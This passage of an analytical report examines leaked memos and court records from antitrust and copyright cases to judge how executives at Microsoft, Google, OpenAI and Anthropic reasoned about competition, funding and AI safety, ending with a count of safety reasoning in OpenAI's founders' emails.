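Employees leaked Altman's and Brin's memos. Antitrust cases can reveal similar remarks about rivals without a leak. To prove that a company illegally kept a monopoly, the government has to show that the company has market power, which roughly means that it could raise prices or let quality slip without losing many customers. Lawyers on both sides therefore ask for documents that show which competitors executives feared, which they ignored and how much they spent to keep up.

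A company accused of monopoly can defend itself with evidence that it felt threatened, such as a frightened memo by one of its executives or a rival's confident plan to replace it. Evidence that its executives felt secure and its rivals had given up helps the government. Employees who know this may choose their words with a court in mind. In *United States v. Google*, the Justice Department accused Google of hiding evidence, partly by training employees to avoid words that monopolists use, according to Ars Technica's *Email Microsoft didn't want seen reveals rushed decision to invest in OpenAI* (2024).

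Copyright cases bring out different documents from antitrust cases. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors accused Meta of training its language models on pirated copies of their books. Such a case depends on what a company copied, where it got the copies and whether the law excuses the copying, so the lawyers look for records of what engineers downloaded and which managers approved it. Rivals matter mainly because competition might explain why the company hurried. *FTC v. Meta* was an antitrust case about social networking. The Federal Trade Commission objected to Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, so its lawyers had less reason to ask about AI than the lawyers in the Google case did.

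### Kevin Scott's email of June 2019

The most revealing private message from the Google case is by a Microsoft executive. The exhibit, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), contains an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Nadella and Bill Gates on the morning of 12 June 2019, along with Nadella's reply. Scott's subject line begins with "Re:", so he was probably answering an earlier message that isn't in the exhibit.

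Scott explained that he had been highly dismissive of the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, then Google's other AI laboratory, while they were competing to produce "the most impressive game-playing stunt". "That was a mistake," he wrote. He began to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built for games to make language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". He then looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, and "got very, very worried".

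Scott's main example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft had "the template for the model" but took about six months to train it, because its computing infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started. Scott reckoned this gave Google a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. He could already see the results in Google Search, where one measure of how well it answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points, and in Gmail, where auto-complete was "getting scarily good".

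He also worried about staffing. Microsoft had "very smart" machine-learning people working on its Bing search engine, on vision and on speech, but the core deep learning teams within these groups were "very small" and had been working with limited ambitions. Even with more resources, the teams would need time to learn how to use them. He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

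The BERT example shows a delay of about one year, so Scott must have based the longer estimate on the small teams or on something in the redacted passages. He was also talking about scale rather than ideas. Karpathy had told Musk in January 2018 that anyone could copy a published algorithm but few could run it at scale. Scott's email supports Karpathy's point, since even Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, struggled to reproduce a published model.

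Nadella replied that evening, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He called it a "very good email" that explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. His wording suggests that he already wanted the OpenAI deal and was glad to have the reasons written down. Scott testified in 2026 that he had discussed OpenAI's new structure with Altman over dinner in 2018 and that Microsoft then had a lot of technical, financial and legal checking to do, so the decision may have been less "rushed" than Ars Technica's headline suggests.

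Nadella didn't include Gates on his reply. According to GeekWire, Nadella said in a deposition that Gates had been clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Leaving Gates off may mean nothing, since Nadella was mainly passing the email on to Hood.

### What the redactions leave

Microsoft persuaded the court to seal the email as confidential business information. The New York Times asked for its release, and a redacted version became public on 30 April 2024, two days before closing arguments. The last two of its four pages are completely blacked out, as are parts of the first two.

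Judge Amit Mehta let Microsoft keep statements about its business strategy secret. He released others because they were relevant to Google's argument about Microsoft's and its own spending on search. Google said competitors had fallen behind because they invested too little, and Scott's admissions supported that claim.

The readable part of the email is therefore the part that bears on Google's defence. Although the subject line is "Thoughts on OpenAI", Scott names OpenAI only once in the readable text and doesn't assess it. He may have discussed its researchers, its unusual structure or the dangers of its work in the redacted pages, so the lack of any mention of safety in the readable text is very weak evidence about what he thought.

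Journalists have also misreported the readable part of the email. Ars Technica reported that Scott was "very, very worried" that he had made "a mistake", but these were separate remarks. He was worried about the gap in training, and his mistake was dismissing the other laboratories. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, quoted Scott as saying he had been "highly dismissive of that", but the exhibit is worded differently.

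### What Microsoft told the public

On 22 July 2019, forty days after the email, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In Microsoft's (2019) press release, Altman said it was "crucial that AGI is deployed safely and securely" and that Microsoft deeply shared this vision. According to Fortune (2019), Nadella said the aim was to democratize AI while keeping safety "front and center", and both companies' AI ethics policies would govern the work. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the money would support AGI with "widely distributed economic benefits" and that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider.

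Nadella wrote the private reply in June and made the public statement in July, so the two can be compared directly. They are compatible, since a company can want to catch up with Google and also want AI to be safe and widely available. But in public he left out the reason he had endorsed in private. That reason was important for judging how cautious the partnership would be, because a company that thinks it is years behind has a strong motive to hurry. The omission has an ordinary excuse, since few chief executives would announce that their company had fallen behind a competitor.

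A confidential memo from June 2019, which became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, also supports this reading. In it, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. According to GeekWire, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead with its own training infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Without OpenAI, he wrote, "gaps in experience and talent" would make it "time-consuming and risky" for Microsoft to build its own programme.

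The memo is better evidence of Microsoft's reasons than the email, because its purpose was to get the directors to approve a specific sum, which meant explaining what the money was for. The second reason it gives is that Microsoft wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, its cloud business, meaning a customer with such heavy demands that Microsoft's engineers would learn what they had to build. Google already had that advantage because it ran its own AI research on its own computers. Hood added a third reason in July, when she told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, most of Microsoft's profit would come from selling it cloud computing.

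### Microsoft's earlier doubts

Messages from *Musk v. Altman* confirm that Scott and his colleagues had once been dismissive. Microsoft's first reaction to OpenAI's launch in December 2015 was about Amazon. Within hours, Nadella noticed that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was among the donors. "Did we get called to participate?" he asked his team. "AWS seems to have sneaked in there."

Microsoft won OpenAI's business from Amazon in 2016 but hesitated when the cost grew. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers so that OpenAI could train a program to beat the best teams at Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would be useful but told Nadella that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI paid Google for the computers instead, although Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI two years earlier so that someone other than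 Google would build AGI first.

By January 2018 Microsoft's executives were debating whether OpenAI was worth keeping as a customer. Scott complained that it treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Scott worried mainly that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and insult Microsoft. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and then "land with some big new innovation that is shared with our competition", as quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work*.

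Scott wasn't wholly dismissive even then. He noted that OpenAI was building credibility among AI researchers "very fast", but the discussion was about publicity and lost customers. Seventeen months later, he told Nadella and Gates that the laboratories he had underrated were years ahead. Google's language models had changed his mind, and OpenAI's charitable mission doesn't seem to have influenced him.

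Scott testified on 13 May 2026 about an email he wrote in March 2018, in which he doubted that OpenAI's donors had meant to fund a closed, for-profit business. Musk's lawyers used the email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Scott said he had only been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, not Musk.

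Hoffman is a believable candidate. He sat on Microsoft's board, and Scott testified, in effect, that he stopped worrying later in 2018, when he learned that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit company himself. But Scott had written "donors", in the plural, and his objection was about the mission they had paid for. He also testified that he hadn't known whether OpenAI released its technology openly. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told him that OpenAI had been "sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet", and Scott confirmed that he had received it. Scott's employer was a defendant when he testified, so what he wrote at the time deserves more weight than his later explanation of it.

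### The fear of becoming IBM

Once Microsoft had invested, its leaders worried about depending too much on OpenAI. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. Nadella warned in an internal email that month that OpenAI might do to Microsoft what Microsoft had once done to IBM. In the early 1980s, IBM had let a much smaller Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

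At the trial he called the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft couldn't afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he wanted access to OpenAI's intellectual property in return. This helps explain why Microsoft cared so much about the clause that would have cut it off from AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft could have lost the technology after giving up computing power its own researchers needed.

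Microsoft also expected a large return for the risk it took. In a January 2023 memo, its president, Brad Smith, told the board to expect a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. A footnote described an increase of 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double the amount in roughly four years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes Nadella's answer that the investments worked out well "because we took the risk", and he told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. Microsoft could have expected a large return while also risking a total loss, but the $92 billion figure contrasts with Altman's advice to OpenAI's first investors to think of their money as a donation.

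That same month, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman offered to be flexible about the date, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best".

The dependence was clearest when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Nadella said in his deposition that he hadn't wanted to hire Altman's team, but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to leave and "go to our competition". Scott emailed colleagues that Sunday to explain the firing, and began by saying that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). The directors, however, later testified mostly about Altman's candour. Scott wasn't part of the board's discussions, so his email is better evidence of what Microsoft believed than of why the board fired Altman.

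### OpenAI's plan for a "super assistant"

In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search. He then had to decide on remedies, the changes Google must make. The Justice Department's proposals that October aimed partly to stop Google from taking over AI search as well, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The U.S. wants to stop Google from monopolizing the nascent AI search*. The remedies hearing in April and May 2025 put many AI documents in evidence, which the U.S. Department of Justice lists in *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025).

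In an internal paper dated 2 December 2024, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that "deeply understands you and is your interface to the internet", as quoted in The Verge's *ChatGPT's goal is to be a 'super assistant'*. It would answer questions, manage calendars, book travel and send emails. People could use it through OpenAI's apps, by phone or through other companies' products, such as Apple's Siri.

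The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* describes two groups of competitors in OpenAI's paper. The short-term competitors were other chatbots, such as Claude, Gemini and Copilot. In the "broader game", they were search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people". OpenAI may have meant only that people could ask ChatGPT instead of a colleague. Still, the last phrase is uncomfortable because OpenAI wrote it shortly before some users became delusional in long conversations with ChatGPT.

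OpenAI considered one rival especially threatening because it could build AI into its products without damaging its existing business, whereas Google might damage its own. The rival's name is redacted. The Decoder guesses that it is xAI, but the description fits Meta at least as well, since Meta can put an assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram without losing search advertising revenue.

In the paper, OpenAI claimed "a research lead", "a compute lead" and "a category-defining brand", and expected these advantages to "last for a while" if it worked hard to maintain them. It also wrote that "we don't rely on ads", which left it free to decide what to build. A year later Google had caught up, and advertising was among the projects Altman postponed in his code red. Strategy papers are partly meant to encourage the staff who read them, so OpenAI may have exaggerated its confidence a little. Even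 so, its planners seem to have underestimated how quickly Google would recover.

ETCentric's *OpenAI Seeks to Make ChatGPT New Gateway to the Internet* points out that the paper helped Google in court by supporting its claim to have real competition. But the government could also use it. OpenAI wrote that it needed a search index, the catalogue of web pages that a search engine looks through, and that "powerful incumbents" would use their reach to favour their own products. OpenAI wanted big companies to give assistants like ChatGPT access to their indexes, so it stood to gain from a strict ruling against Google. The exhibits include an August 2024 email from an OpenAI executive, Michelle Fradin, to Google about Google's search API, which would let other companies' software use Google Search.

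### Did Google see chatbots as a threat?

ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers in December 2022. Google's *Evolution of Search and Assistant Experiences* (2023), one of the remedies exhibits, describes the plan they had in March 2023, called Magi, to "supercharge" search with language models. They thought language models were good at combining information, drafting text and holding a conversation, while search contributed reliability and links to sources.

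Google's presentation *Are LLMs impacting Search usage?* (May 2024) reported no statistically significant effect on mobile searches when people adopted the Gemini app. Searches by Gemini users rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Some of the evidence came from "holdbacks", experiments in which a company keeps a feature from some users and compares them with the rest.

This is fairly good evidence that Google's analysts hadn't found the collapse that some people expected. A finding that chatbots were hurting search would have helped Google in court, so it had no legal reason to invent the opposite result. But the analysts studied people who adopted Google's own chatbot. Their comparison couldn't detect people who gave up Google for ChatGPT, who would be a greater danger to the company.

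In a July 2024 update for its board, Google (2024) also credited AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, with raising one measure of search use slightly, by 1.4 percent where they applied and by 0.18 percent across the United States.

Google also saw that chatbots might need its search engine. Slides posted by the U.S. Department of Justice quote an internal Google document saying that AI models need a way to "anchor their outputs in reality", and that search provides one. Letting a language model look things up, which is known as grounding, reduces its factual errors. In October 2024 Google staff prepared a presentation titled "Anthropic grounding proposal", so they were apparently considering supplying search results to a direct competitor. Whoever owns the best search index could profit from other companies' chatbots or hold them back, which may be why the Justice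 Department wanted remedies that covered AI.

### How often safety comes up

Safety is almost absent from these papers, and where the word does occur it means something closer to product quality.

| Document | Writers | Safety in the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about keeping OpenAI as a customer, January 2018 | Microsoft executives | No reasoning about harm from AI, only a guess about Musk's motives |
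| "Thoughts on OpenAI", June 2019 | Scott and Nadella | None, with most of the email redacted |
| Update for Google's board, July 2024 | Google's search managers | Stronger "TnS" (trust and safety) protections, listed under quality |
| Explainer on AI Overviews, 2024 | Google staff | One reference to "quality and safety" |
| ChatGPT strategy, December 2024 | OpenAI staff | None in the published quotations |

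Google's explainer *How AI Overviews in Search Work* is the weakest evidence of private concern because, according to a note at the top, staff took most of its content from statements already approved for the press.

Horvitz came closest to the subject in January 2018. He had suggested to Brockman that they work together on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans", but sensed little interest. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to win at Dota to show how AI "can crush humans" and so support Musk's warnings about its power. Horvitz was the only one in that discussion who asked what the technology should be for, though he was questioning OpenAI's choice of research more than assessing the danger himself.

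The lawyers' questions explain much of this silence, since a model's safety has little to do with market power. The writers' jobs explain some of it too, since most were salaried executives, not founders. They were deciding whether to spend shareholders' money on computers or how to protect a search business, and nobody had asked them who should govern AGI. Gates, the only company founder in the 2019 exchange, appears in the exhibit only as a recipient. When Microsoft's lawyers set up a company for Altman's team in November 2023, they named it Microsoft RAI Inc., for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", but in the message describing it, Smith wrote about putting money into the subsidiary and supporting Altman "in whatever way is needed".

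## Leaked messages and court records from Anthropic

The antitrust papers hardly mention safety, but most of their writers were salaried executives with other things to decide. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, is a better test. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* notes that the company has long tried to distinguish itself by putting safety first. If safety really drives Anthropic's decisions, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, should give safety reasons when he explains a hard decision to his staff. Two of his messages to staff have leaked, and a copyright lawsuit has exposed how the company collected books to train its models.

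### The message about Gulf money

In July 2025 Amodei told employees on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes its main passages. Amodei admitted that the deals would "enrich dictators", which he called "a real downside", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The American Bazaar quotes another line, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are", and cites CNBC's earlier report that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money.

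Spelled out, his argument has four premises.

1. Anthropic should stay at the frontier, among the companies with the most capable models.
2. Staying there takes an enormous amount of capital.
3. The Middle East has "easily $100B or more", and without access to it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to keep up.
4. Anthropic can take the money without giving the investors a say in what it builds.

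He concluded that Anthropic should seek the investment even though dictators would profit.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which Amodei doesn't defend in the published quotations. He probably assumed his staff already accepted it. The usual case for it is that a careful company with leading models can study their dangers early and influence rivals and governments. But the objection that OpenAI's founding would make its competitors hurry applies to Anthropic too. The third premise is also weaker than it sounds, because "substantially harder" doesn't mean impossible, and $100 billion was his estimate of the region's capital, not of what Anthropic could raise.

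The fourth premise depends on the limits he proposed. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, a brief news summary from Particle.news, reports that Anthropic planned narrow, purely financial deals that would restrict the investors' leverage over its technology. Such terms would keep a Gulf government off the board, but an investor without a vote can still have influence if the company expects to need that investor's money again. For example, Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI, but Altman asked Nadella which new directors he would accept.

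Amodei had earlier argued publicly that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", partly "to avoid being overpowered by authoritarians". He kept to this view after the message leaked. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026) refers to the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries".

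By the tests set out earlier, the Slack message doesn't contradict these statements, because profiting from a company is different from controlling its technology. A government with a small stake and no vote doesn't set the terms for AI. Still, it could spend its profits on its own AI or on repression, so the plan worked against Amodei's publicly stated goal. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls the plan an "ethical reversal". That fairly describes the funding policy, but Amodei hadn't reversed his view of who should control AI.

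### The memo about OpenAI and the Pentagon

By February 2026 the US military was using Claude widely, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that permitted "any lawful use". The talks collapsed on 27 February. President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would restrict the use of its products in military contracts. The same day, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

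Within hours, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees. The Information published it the following Wednesday, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes it at length. Amodei wrote that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" for military uses. He accused Altman of publicly backing Anthropic's limits while signing a contract that undermined them, and of trying to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Amodei also called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies".

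His technical argument is the strongest part of the memo. OpenAI was relying partly on its models to refuse forbidden work, but a model often lacks the information needed to identify such work, such as whether a human will approve a strike or whether a batch of personal records belongs to Americans or foreigners. Someone who wants Americans' records analysed can tell the model that they belong to foreigners. Claude would have the same weakness, which helps explain why Amodei wanted the limits written into the contract.

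He also had first-hand knowledge of Anthropic's negotiations. He wrote that near the end, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". That phrase covered the use he feared most, and he found the request "very suspicious".

Amodei was guessing when he explained other people's motives. He told staff that the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that it hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and that it had supported AI regulation. Greg Brockman and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a pro-Trump fund, so the contrast over donations had some basis. But the quoted passages contain no evidence that donations determined the administration's attitude or that Altman wanted Anthropic punished.

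OpenAI partly conceded the criticism of its contract. In a question-and-answer session on X that weekend, Altman admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He later said the rushed deal looked "sloppy", and the following Monday OpenAI added a ban on the "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Lawyers pointed out that "deliberate" could still permit surveillance the government called incidental. On the charge that Altman was helping to punish a competitor, OpenAI official Connie LaRossa said the company was trying to get Anthropic's designation removed.

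Altman's apparent reply to the memo avoided the technical argument. He said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. It isn't obvious that Anthropic abandoned any democratic norm by declining a contract, although people can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI.

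### What the apology withdrew

The memo leaked on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for its tone and said it did "not reflect my careful or considered views". He said he had written it on a difficult day and that it was now out of date. He also said Anthropic would challenge the supply-chain designation in court.

Amodei didn't specify which views he had withdrawn. In the apology, he didn't address whether Altman lied, whether OpenAI's safeguards were theatre, or whether donations influenced the Pentagon. He also had good reasons to apologize whether or not he had changed his mind. Investors were pressing for a settlement, and he had been trying to revive the talks. He had also insulted possible allies by calling OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch", though many of them had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's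 position.

Amodei wrote in the memo that his main concern was to stop Altman's account from persuading OpenAI's employees. He apparently hoped that the arguments he gave his staff would reach people at OpenAI, so the memo was partly meant to persuade readers outside Anthropic.

In public and in private, he said Anthropic objected to the same two uses, and nothing in the quoted passages suggests that he cared less about them in private. But his public and private accounts of the Pentagon differed. The Information observed that he "kept his cool in public" while writing very differently to employees. On 3 March, four days after the memo, he told a conference that Anthropic and the department had "much more in common than we have differences". He repeated this in the apology, without mentioning his suspicions about the bulk-data phrase or the administration's motives. The omission mattered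 because he privately thought the officials he was negotiating with might be acting in bad faith. He also had an ordinary excuse, since few negotiators voice such suspicions while they still hope for a deal.

### How Anthropic got its books

In August 2024 three authors filed *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit over the books used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gives the chronology of a decision made when the company was weeks old.

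- In January or February 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated.
- In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more from Library Genesis, or LibGen, another pirate library.
- In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror.
- In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get "all the books in the world".

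Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". "Steal" is Alsup's word, and the order quotes only a fragment of Amodei's message, which shows he thought the lawful route would be slow and tedious but not whether he told Mann to use pirate sites. Because Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial, Alsup had to read the evidence in the authors' favour, as Gonzalez Rogers did with Brockman's diary. Still, Anthropic accepted, for its motion only, that it had acted in bad faith.

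Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the books. Turvey contacted major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and the company instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In an internal planning document, Anthropic called this work Project Panama and wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this," according to the Washington Post report extracted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026).

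Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that this secret project was legal. He held that training Claude on books and scanning books the company had bought were both fair use, which is copying the law allows without permission. But he held that fair use did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that August to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The court gave final approval in July 2026 to a settlement of about $3,000 per work before costs, according to Mathur in *How Anthropic ended up paying $1.5 bn for training Claude*. The settlement covers about 480,000 works, according to Mediafax's *SUA. Acord de 1,5 miliarde de dolari aprobat*.

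In August 2026, Anthropic gave a more favourable account in response to Daniel Gilbert, an author who had stayed out of the settlement. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026), the company told the court that it had used the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror books in research training runs from 2021 to late 2022. It said that in October 2022 it stopped a run, removed both collections and started again, at a cost of about $5 million, and that the resulting model became Claude 1. It also said it still uses LibGen text in a filter that blocks outputs matching existing text. No court has tested these claims, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in making them. If they are true, its leaders accepted a real cost to avoid training their first product on those books, though they didn't delete the library.

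This copyright evidence matters because Anthropic asks the public to trust it to follow burdensome rules when nobody is forcing it to. In 2021 its founders broke a rule that they knew would slow them down. The evidence doesn't show how they reasoned about safety, since copyright has little to do with whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### An argument OpenAI made first

Anthropic's argument for taking Gulf money has much the same structure as the argument OpenAI's founders based on their belief in 2015 that nobody could stop AI.

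| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Google builds AGI first | Authoritarian states overpower democracies |
| The remedy | A better-intentioned lab that can compete | A safety-minded company at the frontier |
| The price | Billions of dollars from Microsoft | Investment from the UAE and Qatar |
| The limit on investors | Capped returns and a nonprofit in control | Purely financial stakes |
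| The awkward result | OpenAI paid Google for computers in 2017 | Authoritarian governments would profit from Anthropic |

Neither argument limits how much a company can compromise. If it can do good only at the frontier, almost any compromise that keeps it there seems justified, and so does the next one. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company and then to a public benefit corporation. Goldman reports that Anthropic also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more powerful models safely. Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model simply because it didn't yet know how to make the model safe.

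The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that Anthropic has limits. A company that cared only about staying competitive would probably have accepted "any lawful use", as OpenAI did. Anthropic refused and lost government customers, including the State Department, which began switching to OpenAI. The refusal also won it admirers, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, but Amodei couldn't have counted on that. Anthropic kept its limits on how customers may use its models, though it relaxed one on what it would build.

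Amodei's defenders can add that he told his staff his reasons for the Gulf decision and the strongest argument against it, so employees who disliked his reasoning could argue with him or leave. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, told only investors when they added a profit test to their AGI clause in 2023. This is a real difference, but Amodei also needed to be candid to persuade his staff. Many had joined Anthropic because of its principles and would have noticed the problem themselves, so he had little chance of convincing them without admitting it. The message is good evidence of the argument he thought would satisfy them, but weaker evidence that safety mattered more than growth in the decision.

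### How little discovery Anthropic has faced

Readers know much more about OpenAI's founders than about Anthropic's because one of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk, sued the others. His lawyers asked about control, money and promises, while the authors who sued Anthropic asked what it had copied. The case against Anthropic produced more than 4,000 pages of documents, but the company settled before a trial at which its founders might have had to testify.

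Anthropic also resisted some of the authors' requests, calling one demand for information about its copying overbroad and taking back a spreadsheet that showed which data had trained which models. Alsup held the missing information against the company. In September 2025 a magistrate judge in a separate suit by music publishers ordered Anthropic to hand over the text and catalogue data of its pirate libraries, along with unredacted briefs from the Bartz case, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The order gave the publishers' lawyers access to the material but didn't make it public.

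The public therefore has no Anthropic equivalent of the 2017 emails about shares and board seats. It hasn't seen the founders' private discussions about leaving OpenAI, their negotiations with Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google, or the internal debate over loosening the scaling policy. The 2023 merger talks and Amodei's notes about Altman have come out mostly through other people's accounts, and both concern OpenAI.

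Brockman's question about what would take him to $1 billion became public only because a court case exposed his private journal, and no lawsuit has yet made public a journal by an Anthropic founder. The shorter list of embarrassing messages from Anthropic's founders is therefore not evidence that they behaved better, or that they behaved worse and hid it. Leaks can also distort the picture, because employees and reporters have little reason to circulate a dull memo. The two Amodei memos that leaked are probably more dramatic than most of what he writes to his staff.

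## How much safety reasoning the correspondence contains

OpenAI's founders left enough correspondence to count how often they reasoned about safety, but too few of Anthropic's messages have leaked to do the same for its leaders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects 85 emails and text messages, sent between May 2015 and October 2022, that became public in 2024. That total counts each turn in a text conversation as one message.

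The totals here come from a count made for this report. A message contains safety reasoning if its writer reasons about how AI could do serious harm or how to prevent it. Using the word "safe" isn't enough. In July 2017, for example, Sutskever listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results each year, more GPUs, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". None of them would make an AI safer, except perhaps indirectly, by keeping OpenAI ahead of people its founders trusted less.

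### The count

Fifteen of the 85 messages contain safety reasoning, or about 18 percent. Another eight come close, and including them would raise the share to 27 percent. For example, in the first email Altman wants someone other than Google to build AI first, but he doesn't explain what Google might do wrong. In July 2017 Musk warns that China will do whatever it takes to get OpenAI's work, without saying what harm would follow. Many of these classifications are judgement calls, so another reader could easily reach a slightly different total.

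| Kind of reasoning | Messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power over AGI | 11 | 21 March 2016: Brockman writes that many AIs of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check |
| Control of release and secrecy | 5 | 20 November 2015: Altman wants the board's consent before anyone releases dangerous technology |
| Technical means of making systems behave as intended | 3 | 6 March 2019: Altman's draft announcement warns of machines "pursuing goals misspecified by their operator" |
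| Public regulation | 1 | 24 June 2015: Altman plans a public letter about the constraints the world needs |
| Safety as a recruiting or publicity point | 3 | 31 January 2018: Brockman lists work on safety as a way to keep the "moral high ground" |

Some messages belong to more than one kind, so the numbers add up to more than 15.

The founders wrote mostly about power, and they usually proposed spreading it. In December 2015 Musk drafted an opening for the launch post in which AI would extend "all individual human wills" and evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". Altman's redraft kept the reference to individual wills but cut the one to the sum of humanity. One reader of the archive objects that giving everyone a loyal AI doesn't guarantee a good collective result, since people may fail to coordinate and power could quickly concentrate again. None of the founders raises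 this problem in the archive, though Brockman told *Wired* that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

They wrote much less about how to make an AI do what people want. The three messages on this subject date from 2018 and 2019, and none describes a method. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on a path to solving safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. He gave no grounds for this prediction in the published text, and it was far too optimistic. As Toner later testified, there was no clear way to test whether models are safe.

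In July 2017, Sutskever reported progress against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system. He promised to "completely solve" the problem by the end of August. Eight days later he reported that OpenAI had released an adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle. This was technical work on making systems behave as intended, but he didn't connect it to any serious harm, so it isn't in the count.

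The draft announcement of March 2019 has the fullest list of dangers. It mentions machines with the wrong goals, malicious people subverting AI systems already in use, and an "out-of-control economy" that grows without improving human lives. Nobody lists these dangers in the private emails.

The correspondence contains almost nothing about regulation. Altman didn't tell Musk what constraints his letter would propose, though he had published some proposals on his blog that year. Brockman wanted to offer governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", but he too listed this as a way to keep the moral high ground.

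### Who the founders were writing for

The founders wrote six of the 15 messages at least partly for publication: the two launch drafts, Brockman's answers to *Wired*, Musk's statement to the New York Times, the Charter and the 2019 announcement. That leaves nine private messages in more than seven years, and Hassabis wrote one of those.

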